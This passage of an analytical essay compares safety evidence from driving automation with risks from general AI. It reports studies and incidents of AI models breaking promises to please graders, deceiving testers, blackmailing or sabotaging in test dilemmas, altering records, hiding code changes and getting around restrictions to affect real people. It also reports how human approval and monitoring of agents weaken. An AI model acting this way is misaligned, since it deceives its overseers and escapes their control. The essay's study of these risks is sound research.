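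Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking in earlier and later versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run that aimed at capability and had no safety training (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and a second copy on documents in which those preferences are reversed. They then gave the models a programming task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

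| Test runs with a broken promise | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The later version kept its promise more often than the earlier one when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty, so it was not simply more dishonest. Its behavior depended much more on what the grader was said to reward. The gap between the columns grew from 16 points to 78.

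This is direct evidence against the strong form of the claim, because the same training that raised capability also made the models more likely to side with the grader. Safety tests also become harder to trust, because a model that has learned to please graders may do well on a test and behave differently elsewhere. However, the trend appeared on only some tasks, and a finished model with safety training might behave better.

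OpenAI canceled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Greater capability did not make this model safe enough, but the company found the problem in testing before customers could use it.

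Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, often by getting around a restriction. Anthropic says the impact was minimal. The report describes types of incident but gives no rate, so it cannot show whether newer models do this more or less often.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of a simulated hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran the exercise. The conditions were unusual because the testers had allowed internet access and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards were off. Writing about other incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic argued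 that such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack something.

Rates outside such tests seem to be far lower. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's automated monitoring found that Mythos Preview got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. That could still mean up to 100 cases per million responses, plus any the monitoring missed.

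### Training can reduce misbehavior without changing capability

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. The researchers then gave it different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehavior in the tests |
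|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Better examples, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of the better examples | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own dilemmas | about 1% |

All five rows start with the same model, so the differences come from training, not from greater capability. The last row is the most encouraging because its examples look very different from the test and contain only about a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set in the row above. Training on the advice examples improved the test score and reduced misbehavior in separate automated audits, while training on dilemmas like those in the test improved only the test score.

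The study also supports the weak form of the assumption. Claude rewrote the answers used in the advice examples, and without that step the misbehavior rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues expect newer models to produce such material in fewer steps. But they chose Sonnet 4 for the work because Opus 4, the larger model of the same generation, was more prone to misbehavior.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, similarly found that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability to attack by much more than general gains in capability would predict.

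The extent of these improvements is less clear. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, while Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models more inclined to seek the grader's approval. The results probably differ because the o3 run had no safety training. But a model that sought graders' approval would also score well on Anthropic's tests, so lower misbehavior rates cannot fully rule out approval-seeking.

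New tests keep finding new problems. In July 2026, Anthropic described cases of agents altering records, hiding changes to code and coaching a human to act for them, even though the company had made substantial progress on its original blackmail test. The misbehavior may have shifted from blackmail to less obvious forms, or older models might have done the same things if they had been given the same tests. Finding out which is true would require running the new tests on the old models.

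### Do people supervise agents less as they gain experience?

Human supervision could catch some of these mistakes and some of this misbehavior. When Anthropic studied agent autonomy, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval. The study compared real-world use by newer and more experienced users.

| Use of Claude Code | Newer users | Experienced users |
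|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions fits this explanation, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users supplied missing technical details or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The study also did not measure how many dangerous actions users missed.

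Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, or because they trusted it more and noticed less.

Asking users to approve every action is not a strong safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

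The testers also became less careful as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, much as Bainbridge's argument about monitoring reliable machines would predict. The effect on harm is smaller than this drop suggests, because the share of dangerous commands they missed rose only from 83% to 95%. If the agent proposed 13% fewer dangerous commands, that would offset the whole decline.

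The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasize the weakness of human review, because it published the result to explain why an automated check would replace these requests by default on several of its subscription plans from August 2026. But the gap is large and consistent with how users behave, since by Anthropic's count they start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

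People pay more attention when they have a real decision to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to approve a single action. They may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous, but either way they are reading it.

People also supervise agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic looked at tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through its service for software developers. People were involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. More capable agents will probably do more of the complex work, so the share of actions that anyone reviews could fall even if nobody becomes less careful.

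That outcome is not inevitable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that a developer can decide how much autonomy to give an agent separately from how capable it is. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% were actions that appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Those roughly 8,000 actions are enough to do real damage, but an agent that asked permission only for them would interrupt its user about once in every 125 actions, and the user might have more reason to read each request.

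## What the cases share, and where driving differs from general AI

The table lists the nine driving cases roughly in order of how much of the driving the system does.

| Case and what it added | Who supervises | Best evidence | Effect on total harm | New ways to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes: steering during hard braking | The driver | NHTSA crash comparisons, 1995–2007 | Deaths level, all crashes slightly down | More cars running off the road |
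| Stability control: automatic correction of skids | The driver | NHTSA comparisons of fatal crashes | Fatal crashes down 14% for cars and 28% for light trucks | None found |
| Automatic emergency braking (AEB): braking just before a collision | The driver | PARTS study of 98 million vehicles | Front-to-rear crashes down by about half | Needless braking, effect unknown |
| BMW, Nissan and Cadillac: lane centering added to cruise control | The driver, constantly | Insurance claims and police reports | No clear change | None visible in crash data |
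| Ford BlueCruise: hands-free driving on motorways | The driver, with a camera checking | NTSB investigation of two fatal crashes | Unknown | Inattentive drivers hitting stopped cars |
| Tesla Autopilot: steering and speed control, mainly for motorways | The driver, with a steering sensor checking | NHTSA review of 956 crashes | Unknown, perhaps a small fall | Drivers canceling the steering without noticing |
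| Tesla Full Self-Driving (FSD): whole routes, including city streets | The driver, with a camera checking | Tesla's crash rates by type of road | Probably fewer crashes per mile | Running red lights, entering wrong lanes |
| Cruise: taxis with nobody at the wheel | Remote staff | Reconstruction of one crash | Unknown | Dragging a trapped pedestrian |
| Waymo: taxis with nobody at the wheel | Remote staff, when the car asks | 271 million driverless miles and a separate IIHS study | Injury crashes down 82% off freeways, deaths unknown | Entering closed lanes, passing school buses |

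The stability control figures, which Kahane and Dang cite, are NHTSA's 2007 estimates for all fatal crashes. The evidence about total harm is weakest for the four systems that a driver must watch constantly.

### Four explanations, and the cases that fit them worst

Features that act briefly in danger may help more than those that work all the time. Or the driver's role may matter most, and harm may fall when a feature leaves the driver's job unchanged or removes it, but not when it makes the driver supervise the system. People may also offset a safety gain by driving more or using the system on new roads. Results may also depend less on capability than on the operator, meaning the company that sells or runs the system, and on its incentives, the limits it sets and how closely it monitors use.

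None of these explanations fits every case. The one about the driver's job does best.

| Case | Brief action | Driver's job | Wider use | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes | No | Partly | Unclear | No |
| Stability control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worst fit |
| AEB | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly |
| BMW, Nissan, Cadillac | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ford BlueCruise | Unclear | Partly | Unclear | Yes |
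| Tesla Autopilot | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Tesla FSD | No | Worst fit | Worst fit | Unclear |
| Cruise | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Waymo | Worst fit | Yes | Partly | Partly |

IIHS contrasts features that intervene only when danger arises with partial automation, which works constantly. The results for stability control and AEB support the idea that brief intervention is better. So does the lack of a clear benefit in the BMW, Nissan and Cadillac studies, though drivers' light use of those systems could also explain that result. Waymo fits the idea worst, because its software drives all the time and its measured fall in injury crashes is the largest in the table. Limiting the idea to cars with human drivers would exclude Waymo, but it still wouldn't explain why anti-lock brakes, which act for a few seconds at a time, left the number of deaths unchanged.

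Stability control and AEB both act briefly and leave the driver's job unchanged, so it is hard to tell which trait matters. Waymo's system lets us separate the two, because it works continuously but leaves no driver to get bored, and crashes fell. Anti-lock brakes fit only partly, because they changed the driver's job in an emergency. The driver had to keep pressing a shaking pedal while steering well.

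FSD is the hardest case for this explanation. Its drivers only watch for most of a trip, yet they probably have fewer major collisions than people driving Teslas themselves on the same types of road. So watching can work, at least for some drivers and some failures. It failed in the BlueCruise crashes, where the drivers had seconds to notice a stopped car and did not brake.

The effect of wider use is the hardest to test, because few studies measure how much extra driving a feature causes, but it could be large. In the University of Texas study, automatic braking raised the increase in driving from 10% to 19%, which amounts to about 8% more driving (1.19 ÷ 1.10 = 1.082). Suppose a car runs into the vehicle ahead in a fifth of its crashes. Preventing 49% of those would cut its total crashes by 10%, but with the extra driving the total would fall by only 2% (0.902 × 1.082 = 0.976). The one-fifth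 is invented, and the extra miles may be safer than average, but the example shows how a feature can prevent many of the crashes it targets and still change the total very little.

FSD also fits this explanation worst. Tesla took it onto city streets, and the reported reductions on arterial roads and urban collector streets were at least as large as on motorways. Waymo's experience is mixed, because its airbag crash rate fell as it drove more city miles, but its move to freeways brought the work zone failures. Stability control fits well, since drivers did not offset the gain by taking bends faster, and the gain lasted.

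### How much depends on the company?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, like electricity, and to stay under human control. They also argue that operators matter, and compare four self-driving companies. Waymo expanded cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics accuse of using customers as testers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety contributed to commercial success.

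Four companies are too few to establish that, and even the ranking by safety is uncertain. Carrier Management (2026) reports that of the 159 crashes IIHS's researchers judged likely or possibly reportable to the police, 89 involved Waymo and 50 involved Cruise. Only Waymo's mileage was available, so nobody outside Cruise can say whether its cars crashed more often per mile. The evidence against Cruise is mainly the dragging, the blocked emergency crews and its incomplete account to regulators. Those are failures of an operator, but they don't show how much of the difference in crashes came from the operator rather than the software.

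Waymo also credits its methods. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) describes a separate system in the car that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo tried the "end-to-end" networks that rivals such as Tesla use and concluded that they had too few safeguards. Waymo published its lessons in August 2026, and by October its cars were again driving into closed lanes. Its safeguards did not prevent this error, though they may have prevented many others.

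Stability control fits the operator explanation worst. It prevented many deaths even though carmakers don't monitor how people use it and drivers barely know it is there. AEB fits only partly, because carmakers decided how quickly to install it and how to tune it, but newer systems also prevented more crashes than older ones. Operators matter more for systems that drive continuously, because the company decides where the system runs, how fast it goes and what happens when the driver looks away. Tesla's driverless Cybercabs could provide a better test because they operate in Austin, as do Waymo's cars, but only if Tesla publishes their mileage.

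### Is risk highest in the middle?

If the main problem is that drivers must watch the system, risk might rise as cars take over more of the driving, then fall once they no longer need a driver. In De Gruyter's *Automated Vehicles*, the engineers Bengler, Deml, Flemisch, Stiller and Winner call the dangerous middle range the "unsafe valley of automation", where "valley" means a dip in safety.

They describe a different danger on each side of the valley. On the near side, the driver of a partially automated car believes it needs little attention; their example is the first version of Autopilot. On the far side, the car does most of the driving but has no adequate way to reach safety if the driver cannot take over, perhaps because of illness. They think safeguards can bridge the valley, so they do not treat it as a reason to stop. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021)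 takes a similar view of Level 3, where car and driver share responsibility, calling it a "perhaps necessary, but not desirable, transitional step".

The picture is a concept, and its designers did not draw it from crash rates. The measured results look different.

| Level | System | Change in crashes | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AEB | −49%, front-to-rear crashes | Similar cars without AEB |
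| 2 | Autopilot | About −10%, very uncertain | Teslas with active safety features only |
| 2 | FSD | −49%, major collisions | Manually driven Teslas |
| 3 | Very few cars | No crash rate | |
| 4 | Waymo | −82%, injury crashes | Human drivers in the same areas |

There is no hump in these figures, but they can't form a curve because each row counts a different kind of crash and has a different comparison group. Autopilot and FSD are compared with cars that already brake automatically, whereas Waymo's benchmark includes old cars and drunk drivers. To draw the curve, researchers would need crash rates at each level of automation for similar drivers on the same roads, with a record of what the system was doing. No such data exist, and even if they did, there would be almost none for Level 3.

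The levels may also be the wrong measure of capability. BlueCruise and FSD are both Level 2, though FSD can do far more. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines, which implies that harm within Level 2 should rise before it falls, as supervised systems get better and their drivers relax. But in Tesla's figures, FSD's rate of major collisions was 29% lower in 2025 than in 2024, after adjustment for the type of road.

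Crashes could have fallen by 29% even if drivers became worse at supervising FSD. If its failures had halved, for example, drivers would have missed a 42% larger share of them (0.71 ÷ 0.5 = 1.42). Checking this would require a count of the failures that drivers caught as well as those they missed.

### Published comparisons between cars and AI

Writers on AI borrow the scale of levels from driving more often than anything else. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers describe agents, cites an adaptation by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. Their Level 1 system can do a single automated task, while a Level 3 system does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. Because it counts tasks, this version loses a useful part of the driving scale, which specifies who must watch the road at each level.

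In *Relational Archetypes*, Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2026) compare relationships instead of levels. A driverless taxi assists its passenger while competing with a taxi driver for work, and an AI agent can assist a manager while competing with junior programmers. Their framework is preliminary and they have not tested it, but it is a reminder that a study of only an AI system's users could miss harm to everyone else.

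Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, uses the driving record to warn about AI more broadly in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). She argues that driving software and language models both make statistical guesses from their training data, so both struggle in situations that data doesn't reflect. She also argues that automation moves human error from driving to coding, where it is harder to find.

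One of Cummings's examples is a Cruise robotaxi that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The software had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where the articulated bus ended, and it rejected lidar data that showed the correct position. Cummings concludes that companies must keep updating their models as the world changes, and that regulators should set limits on where AI systems may operate.

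Cummings wrote that self-driving cars had "roughly twice the rate of rear-end collisions" of human drivers. A later IIHS study found no such increase for Waymo, whose cars also had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A system built on statistical guesses can therefore crash much less often than people do. But Waymo's trouble with closed lanes and school buses is close to what Cummings predicted about unfamiliar situations, and the argument for outside oversight does not depend on the rear-end figure.

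Narayanan and Kapoor use cars to argue that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed a few hours to surpass people. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which provided better data. That took over two decades, because companies could expand only as far as safety allowed each time around the loop. If general AI follows the same path, people will have time to find its faults while few depend on it.

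The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects much faster progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system. It also notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, self-driving cars took decades because their software learned inefficiently from data, a problem later AI may not have.

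The reply is persuasive about adoption, because a doctor can open a chatbot on a phone without the kind of permit a city can require before robotaxis use its streets. Waymo's slow expansion let regulators find faults while the fleet was small, so judging general AI by the driving record would be too optimistic. The comparison with a teenager learning to drive is weaker. Showing that a fleet rarely kills anyone takes much more evidence than learning to drive passably, and a system that learned better would still need that evidence.

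### Where the comparison holds up

Both cars and general AI meet situations that their developers did not foresee. Bengler and colleagues expect that engineers will train cars to handle each known case and then meet another unlikely one. General AI has far more kinds of situation to cover, so a comparison with driving is too optimistic. The comparison could also be too pessimistic, because broader AI may handle some rare cases better than narrow driving software does. Waymo, for example, uses vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, to help its cars make sense of scenes such as an officer's hand signals. But Waymo says these models are still too slow to control the car, and its recall over hand signals shows that it had not fully solved this problem.

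Human oversight fails in similar ways in both fields. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a person who must approve every action of an AI system tends to become a "rubber stamp", much as Autopilot drivers learned to nudge the wheel to satisfy its attention monitor. But a driver may have two seconds to react, while someone checking a contract or a program can take an hour, run a test or ask a colleague. Oversight should therefore work better than it does in driving when people can check the work before it takes effect. It should work worse when the supervisor does not understand the work, because few people can tell whether a long program contains a hidden flaw, while almost any driver can recognize a red light.

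Stopping when uncertain is also safer for a general AI system than for a car, so the driving record overstates this risk for general AI. A robotaxi that stops because it cannot decide what to do may block an ambulance, but an agent that stops halfway through a report usually blocks nobody.

Errors shared by many copies of a system are a problem in both fields, and can overwhelm the people meant to help. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, which put out traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops and sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm before moving. The team was large enough to handle independent problems, but when many cars had the same problem, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood still in clusters.

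Driving understates how large such failures could be in general AI. Waymo has a few thousand cars, while the AI Futures Project puts ChatGPT's use at a few hundred million conversations a day. A fault that appeared in one conversation in a million would still occur hundreds of times a day. An AI company can correct a model on its own servers for everyone at once, as Waymo can with its cars, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

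### Where general AI is different

Driving systems have one defined task, to reach a destination without hitting anything or breaking the law. Millions of people also drive, so their crash rate provides a benchmark. General AI has no single task, and what counts as harm changes with the work. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that ideas of safety have to become more nuanced as a system's abilities grow. Human benchmarks are also scarce. Narayanan and Kapoor note that GPT-4's reported score in the top 10% on the bar exam is little evidence of how well it could practice law, because the exam tests knowledge more than a lawyer's everyday skills. Nobody has a reliable count of how often human lawyers harm their clients. Even if AI has reduced harm, it would therefore take longer to tell than it did for driving.

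Car companies must report certain crashes, and Waymo publishes its mileage. AI companies publish much less about their own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) looks at how far these companies let AI do AI research, on a scale from AL0 to AL5. Anthropic has voluntarily reported levels, but only as overall shares, and OpenAI reports agents' success rates for each category of task, but not the levels. An overall share doesn't show whether AI does every step in some line of research. If a company reported that AI led 30% of tasks, for example, those tasks could be scattered across many projects or make up the whole of a few.

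Missing reports also weaken the pressure on companies to fix problems. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. After a crash, investigators can usually connect the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about which harms social media causes. Some uses of AI will resemble transport, and for those the driving record may be a fair guide to companies' incentives. It overstates those incentives for uses such as companionship or political advice, where harm builds up slowly and has many causes.

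A car crash also does limited damage. It may kill several people, but it can't spread to other cities. Most AI mistakes do far less harm than a crash, but the worst could do more, so driving is a poor guide to both. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are generally optimistic, accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss.

A good record can be misleading when disasters are rare. Suppose an AI system causes 1,000 small errors a year, each costing $1,000, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. A more capable version halves the errors but raises the yearly chance of disaster to 1 in 10,000.

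| Expected harm per year | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Disaster | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $1,100,000 | $1,500,000 |

Expected harm rises by more than a third, but in almost every year the records would show only that errors had halved. The problem is milder for deaths in robotaxi crashes, because Waymo will eventually drive far enough to measure their rate, whereas nobody could wait for enough AI disasters to do the same.

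Deliberate misuse barely appears in the driving record. Drivers who defeated Autopilot's steering sensor wanted less work, and hardly any meant to hurt someone. Some users of general AI do intend harm, and greater capability helps them too. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a model cannot easily refuse them all, because a criminal planning a fraudulent email campaign can ask it to summarize public profiles and then to write a persuasive message, and neither request is harmful by itself. They would rely mainly on defenses outside the model, such as email filters, and note that defenders can use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. The driving record therefore understates the risk of misuse, but how much depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, which crash statistics cannot settle.

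The driving record also contains no case of a system working against its operator. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian because its software misclassified a collision, but the software did not try to hide the mistake from engineers. Some language models have deceived their testers, and training can make a model more responsive to what it predicts a grader will reward. Such a fault may disappear during testing and return in use, whereas a car that misreads traffic cones will generally misread them in both.

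Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe of this kind speculative. They expect companies to give AI systems important decisions only after the systems have proved reliable in less important ones. By their account, a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would never be given important decisions. They treat deception as an engineering problem, and expect AI to help detect it. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and other controls can work while AI is roughly as capable as people, but says they cannot work against a much more capable system that is trying to defeat them. It compares this to the position of an intelligence agency, which has to worry that its own staff might be working for the enemy, however good its computer security is.

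Companies introduced driverless cars by extending trust gradually, an approach that should catch AI systems that fail openly but is much weaker against a system that behaves well because it is under test. The driving record understates that risk, by an amount that depends on how capable AI becomes. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, members of both camps write that they agree AI will be a normal technology before "strong AGI", a very advanced form of artificial general intelligence, but disagree about what comes after. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) questions even the comparison with earlier technologies, on the grounds that AI is far harder to understand than electricity or the internet.
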